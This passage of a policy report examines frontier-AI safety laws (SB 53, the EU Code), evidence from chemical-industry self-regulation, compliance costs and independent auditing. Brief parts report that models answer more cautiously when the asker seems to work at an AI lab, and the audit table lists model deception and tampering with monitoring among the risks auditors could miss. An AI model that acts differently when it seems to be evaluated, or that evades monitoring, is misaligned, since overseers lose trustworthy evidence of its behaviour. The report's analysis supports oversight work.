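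It is less clear whether the law led OpenAI to tighten containment in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face is the most obvious cause, and the company might have acted without pressure from regulators. But state attorneys general were demanding answers from August, and on the day California sued, OpenAI announced outside monitoring of its pre-release tests. Legal pressure may well have influenced the timing. If so, it came mainly from investigations under general consumer law, since California had concluded that SB 53 did not even require a report.

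The clearer examples of governments changing a release involve other kinds of law. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to training on personal data, and an age check. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access.

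Both governments could stop a company from offering a product, and both got a quick response. The European Commission has had a similar power over general-purpose models since August 2026, but SB 53 gives California no power to halt a release.

Delaying or withholding a release does not necessarily improve safety. A delay counts as a safety improvement only if the company uses the time to test or fix something. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The dispute was largely about privacy law and training on Europeans' posts. Europeans did not get access to the models, but Meta still released them elsewhere.

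Outsiders could easily miss an effect of this kind. If a company ran an additional biology test because it had to justify its decision in a Model Report, the evidence might exist only in a confidential file at the AI Office. Without revealing any company's secrets, the AI Office could compare successive reports from the same developer and publish combined results, such as how many companies had added tests or brought in independent evaluators. California's Office of Emergency Services could do something similar, also without revealing secrets, with the summaries of internal-use risks it receives.

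### Evidence from chemical plants

The chemical industry tried both voluntary and legally required planning decades ago. Its reputation was already declining in the 1980s when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

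King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with the emissions reports that American factories must file each year. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were. A large plant normally emits more than a small one, so they measured each facility against its peers:

**relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for that size and type of facility**

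Members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where one point is roughly the typical spread between similar facilities. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence that members did worse is weak, but King and Lenox found no sign that they did better.

The study also shows why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. After Responsible Care began, the yearly rate at which members cut their toxicity-weighted emissions rose by only about two percentage points, while non-members' rate rose by about 11. An observer who looked only at the industry total, which fell by nearly half over the period, could easily have credited the programme. King and Lenox warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and that the programme may have improved outcomes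 the study did not measure, such as worker safety.

In the 1990s, 14 state governments took a different approach, adopting laws that required plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals but let them choose their own goals and methods. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those covered by such laws with the rest. Covered plants cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, citing Bennear's earlier work, report that covered facilities cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable ones. Bennear also examined whether covered plants had started reporting fewer chemicals, which could make them look cleaner than they were.

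The studies compared different groups of plants, so they do not establish that promises fail and planning laws work. States that passed such laws may also have differed from other states in ways that are hard to measure. Coglianese and Nash found that the effects of management-based programmes, including planning rules, ranged from clearly positive to nonexistent. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI and point to falls in foodborne illness after similar food-safety rules, but they caution that good results are "never guaranteed".

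The table compares the conditions in the two industries.

| | Responsible Care | State planning laws | Laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the duty** | Trade association | State law | EU and state law |
| **Who sets the targets** | Each company | Each plant | Mostly each developer, though the EU can reject weak criteria |
| **Measure of results** | Yearly emissions from each facility | Yearly emissions from each plant | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
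| **Comparison group** | Companies outside the association | Plants in other states | Very few similar developers outside the laws |
| **Sample** | About 1,500 companies | Just over 31,000 plants | A few companies |

The part that applies best to AI is how planning can change a decision. Coglianese and Nash explain that managers may never look for an improvement because searching takes time and money. Once a law makes them look, they often adopt the changes that also save money, such as using less of an expensive chemical. An AI company that must test whether its model gives weapons advice might likewise discover that an inexpensive filter blocks most of it.

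Many participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that planning rules alone could lead companies to invest heavily or change their business strategy. Holding back a profitable model is much more like those decisions than like saving money on chemicals. Planning rules for AI should therefore be more likely to produce better records and cheap safeguards than long delays in releasing models.

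The lack of a public measure matters most. Regulators could see whether a chemical plant's reported emissions fell, although even those figures needed checking. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The same would be true of AI incident reports. If the number doubled next year, the cause could be more dangerous models or more honest reporting by developers.

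King and Lenox also contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, where self-regulation reportedly worked well. Like frontier AI, that industry had few companies. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish operators that ignored the industry's own inspectors. AI developers compete intensely, and no regulator has yet fined a developer under the new rules for frontier models.

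### What the rules cost

Google's Kent Walker warned that the AI Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, and OpenAI told California's governor that young firms often cannot absorb compliance costs the way large ones can. Coglianese and Nash's findings from other industries support OpenAI's complaint: large multinational companies can often run sophisticated management systems, while small and medium-sized ones may struggle. California and New York spare small developers most of the burden by setting a revenue threshold. The EU's main threshold is training compute, so a smaller company with one large model can face the full set of duties.

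Writing documents is probably the smaller part of the cost for a leading developer. As a rough comparison, one conference participant guessed that the paperwork for an American rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of management time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. A study of such accidents covered more than 15,000 facilities, which would put the time at less than seven hours a year for each. A frontier developer has far more to do, including expensive tests, but it may spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a single leading system.

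Delay can cost much more. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and expects a new model to raise that by 5%, or $2.5 billion. Each week of delay then costs it about $48 million in revenue. The EU and the three states do not make developers wait for approval, so a delay would come from finishing tests or fixing problems. The rules are partly meant to make developers take that time, but a company would still count the delay as a cost.

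A less obvious problem is false reassurance. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) warns that voluntary programmes can increase the remaining danger by giving the false impression that firms have controlled a risk. It also notes that under management-based rules, a regulator can hardly tell whether firms are planning responsibly. A developer's polished safety framework could mislead customers and legislators in the same way.

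Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how much the rules reduce the chance of a disaster:

**reduction in yearly risk needed to break even = yearly cost of the rules ÷ damage from the disaster**

If compliance cost ten developers $20 million each a year, they would spend $200 million a year in total. To justify that by preventing a disaster that did $1 billion in damage, roughly the lowest amount that counts as catastrophic in California, the rules would have to cut the disaster's yearly probability by 20 percentage points, which is implausible. For a disaster that did $100 billion in damage, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough. The rules could easily have an effect that small without anyone being able to detect it in the record of a few companies over a few years.

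## Should the law set the safety standard, and who should check it?

The state laws hold each developer to a standard it wrote itself, and only Illinois will require independent checks of compliance, starting in 2028. Some people would keep this arrangement and rely on transparency. Others want minimum standards in law, licensed private regulators or government approval before release. Independent audits are compatible with all four approaches, but their value is limited by the standard the auditor uses.

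### Leaving the rules to developers

The policy analyst Dean Ball defends laws that let developers decide what goes in their frameworks. In Gallagher's summary of the argument, SB 53's lack of prescribed safeguards is arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball thinks technologists should lead instead.

Recent history partly supports this argument. The EU has not raised its compute threshold even though the leading models now far exceed it. A statute requiring Anthropic's quick biology tests would have kept companies running them long after they had stopped learning much from them. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also favours a limited law, though it argues that SB 53's value depends on how officials carry it out and whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

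Openness helps only if outsiders can use what companies publish. The experts Governor Newsom convened before SB 53 warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes this warning and argues that without outside verification, California may enforce the law only in egregious cases.

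Vague frameworks make the problem worse. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because the companies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Someone reading such a framework might not be able to tell when the company would stop.

### Minimum standards in law

The Midas Project wants the law to specify what a safety framework must contain. Gallagher argues that a system in which companies write their own rules "will converge on the weakest rules", because a company with strict rules loses ground to its rivals. Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, which is consistent with this argument, although some of those changes were sensible. A legal minimum would also apply to rivals, which would partly address Anthropic's main reason for dropping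 its promise to pause.

Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical details, and points to accounting as a model. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, writes the rules for company accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees it. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, is fairly close to this arrangement.

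Minimum standards for how a company makes decisions would probably be the easiest to write now. The median company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Legislators could require both without settling any scientific question. A minimum standard for preventing loss of control would be much harder to write, because nobody has a proven method. A weak standard might even do harm by letting a company tell critics it has done everything the law requires.

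California may soon try this approach. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. The proposals include independent checks throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

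California Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature in January on standards, verification and shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). But the state's last attempt at strict rules ended in a veto, and legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, so any new law could be much weaker than the recommendations.

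### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who advised on Newsom's recommendations, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. Their system would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model will help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods will achieve the outcome.
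3. Each developer must choose one of these regulators, pay it and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

A private regulator could change a test within weeks and pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for AI companies. Private regulators would also compete to find cheaper and better methods. Elected governments would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

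The fourth step is the weak point, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the developers under a careful regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lenient regulator have a 1% chance. The lenient regulator would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), compared with 99% for the careful one. The government could rarely tell them apart by results, so it would have to judge their methods, which takes the expertise it was hoping the regulators would provide. Developers would also have a reason to choose the lenient regulator.

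California has moved towards a more limited version of the idea. An Assembly committee analysed a bill sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. The bill would have had a state commission write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and a more advanced one for going well beyond it. Specially qualified private auditors could have assessed a model against the advanced standards. This design keeps private bodies from writing the rules, but gives up much of the flexibility that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

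### Approval before release

A stricter system would require a developer to convince the government that a model is safe before releasing it. The United States adopted this approach for medicines after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). After the thalidomide disaster, it also required drugmakers to show that their drugs work.

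Under SB 53, California has to show that a developer broke the law. Requiring approval before release would instead make the developer show that its model is safe, as drug companies must do for their products. The argument for requiring approval is strongest for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they have been downloaded.

A medicine has a defined use and stays the same after approval, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and its developer may update it every few weeks. If models also needed approval, officials would have to approve each update or decide which ones were too small to need it. They would also need enough specialists to avoid long delays, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep them.

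Approval can also become a formality. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer do too much of its own certification. A government could use its veto to control political content, as China does, or use it without any published safety standard, as the US administration did when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

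Few current American proposals go this far. The Senate's September draft would have let the government block unsafe models, but officials would still have had the burden of acting. A proposed California ballot measure would create an independent commission to regulate frontier AI companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The commission could run an approval system if the law gave it that power.

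### What an auditor would do

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out in detail how independent checks could work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits, led the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a developer may protect its chatbot well while its staff use an unreleased model with fewer safeguards.

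They propose four levels of audit, and give rough estimates of the cost:

| Level | Typical length | Evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal information, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Internal records, interviews and repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
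| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier AI generally and level 2 audits as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits.

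A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle to audits than money. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. In an interview with Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he also says that auditors mainly need access to staff, and warns that a million documents can be as useless as none.

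Even good access may not reveal how a model normally behaves. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who tests a model openly could get a slightly flattering result. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not yet know how to solve this.

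### One audit with two results

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive overruled the safety advisers and released Heron, the fictional model that gave novices too much help with biology. A year later, an auditor checks whether OpenAI followed its framework:

- Staff tested a version of Heron that almost never refuses, as they were supposed to.
- The advisers received the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report before the release.
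- The chief executive had the authority to overrule them, and the board could have reversed the decision.

The auditor concludes that OpenAI complied. Now suppose the auditor also has to decide whether the framework protects the public well enough. Heron's monitoring catches only 60% of attempts that use a certain wording. OpenAI bans the users it catches, but a determined person could open a new account each time. If each attempt has the same independent chance of being caught, then over five attempts:

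**chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%**

A framework that lets the chief executive release Heron in this condition looks inadequate. But if the monitoring caught 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five got through would fall to 23%. The auditor would need a standard from outside OpenAI to judge whether that was low enough, and would also need to know how much a successful attempt would help someone make a weapon.

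A careful company can also fail the first kind of audit. A company that finished its tests a few days late, as Anthropic once did, would be in breach even if its safeguards were excellent. Gallagher expects the opposite problem with Anthropic's compliance framework, because the company could probably pass an audit against it easily.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial audits show that outsiders can examine a company's secrets and publish a conclusion without revealing them. But many people don't realize that an auditor can confirm that a company's accounts are accurate even if the company is about to fail, or that an audit does not guarantee that nobody has committed fraud. Customers could similarly mistake a favorable AI audit for proof that a model is safe.

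Auditors also approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments firm, before both collapsed in scandals. Brundage and colleagues use these cases to warn against auditors that depend on a few large clients. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is more hopeful, because the Enron scandal also brought down the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which shows that auditors have a lot to lose. However, that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

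After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They acknowledge, however, that conflicts of interest continued in accounting after the reform.

The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with four clients might lose a quarter of its income by offending one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose their own. A levy on developers could pay for it, much as New York already charges them to fund its AI office. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI notes that California's November recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays auditors.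 Those decisions will strongly affect whether auditors can criticise a company without risking their income.

Evaluators' independence can depend on their relationships with a company's staff as well as on money. Amodei wants to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would give them the contact with staff that Chiodo recommends. But Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators might come to see the staff as friends. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but they would know less about the company.

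*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators are also attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Such ties don't make a test result wrong, but publishing the methods would help people who distrust the evaluators check it.

### After a bad finding

If the auditor finds that Heron's monitoring is too weak, Brundage and colleagues would let Heron fix the problem before the auditor publishes, which makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. They would have the auditor assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason. Amodei would let Anthropic remove sensitive information from its evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards still expects commercial and political interests to influence what companies remove.

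Publication may not be enough if a company refuses to act. In Illinois, for example, the Attorney General would have little to enforce if a dangerous weakness violated no rule. The European Commission can already order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, praised California's recommendations for including a similar power for the state to require corrective action.

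### Three ways to strengthen the present laws

AVERI's work addresses the lack of independent verification in SB 53. It gives legislators a method to build on but doesn't set the standards, and it deals mainly with models whose weights are private. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business if audits became mandatory.

In November, AVERI supported California's plan to combine minimum government standards with independent verification. It also agreed that a company that spends heavily on AI research should count as a large developer whatever its revenue. Otherwise, a well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model and escape most of SB 53's duties because its revenue was low.

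The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) on 10 November, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The paper presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes, by trusting companies to design their own safeguards and having the government verify their claims. It lists choices California must make in carrying out the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and which incident reports to deal with first.

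The Carnegie report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Better incident reporting would address the gap that left OpenAI with no duty to tell California about the Hugging Face attack. More detailed frameworks would make companies' promises easier to check. But those promises could still be too weak, and an official who received a worrying report would still need the power to act on it.

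Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices. Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives incident reports.

Zhu proposes a narrower reform, which would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would fill a gap, because California's justifications and the EU's changelogs can be too general to show what changed. For example, when Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, its written summaries did not clearly identify two of the five material changes, although a marked-up copy showed all five.

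This duty would also help auditors, because an auditor who reads only the current framework may never notice that a company has dropped an important promise. It would take little extra work, and the EU's AI Office already receives the documents it would need to check the lists. However, even a complete list would not stop a company from weakening its framework, and a company could dispute which changes were material or hide an important one among dozens of trivial edits.
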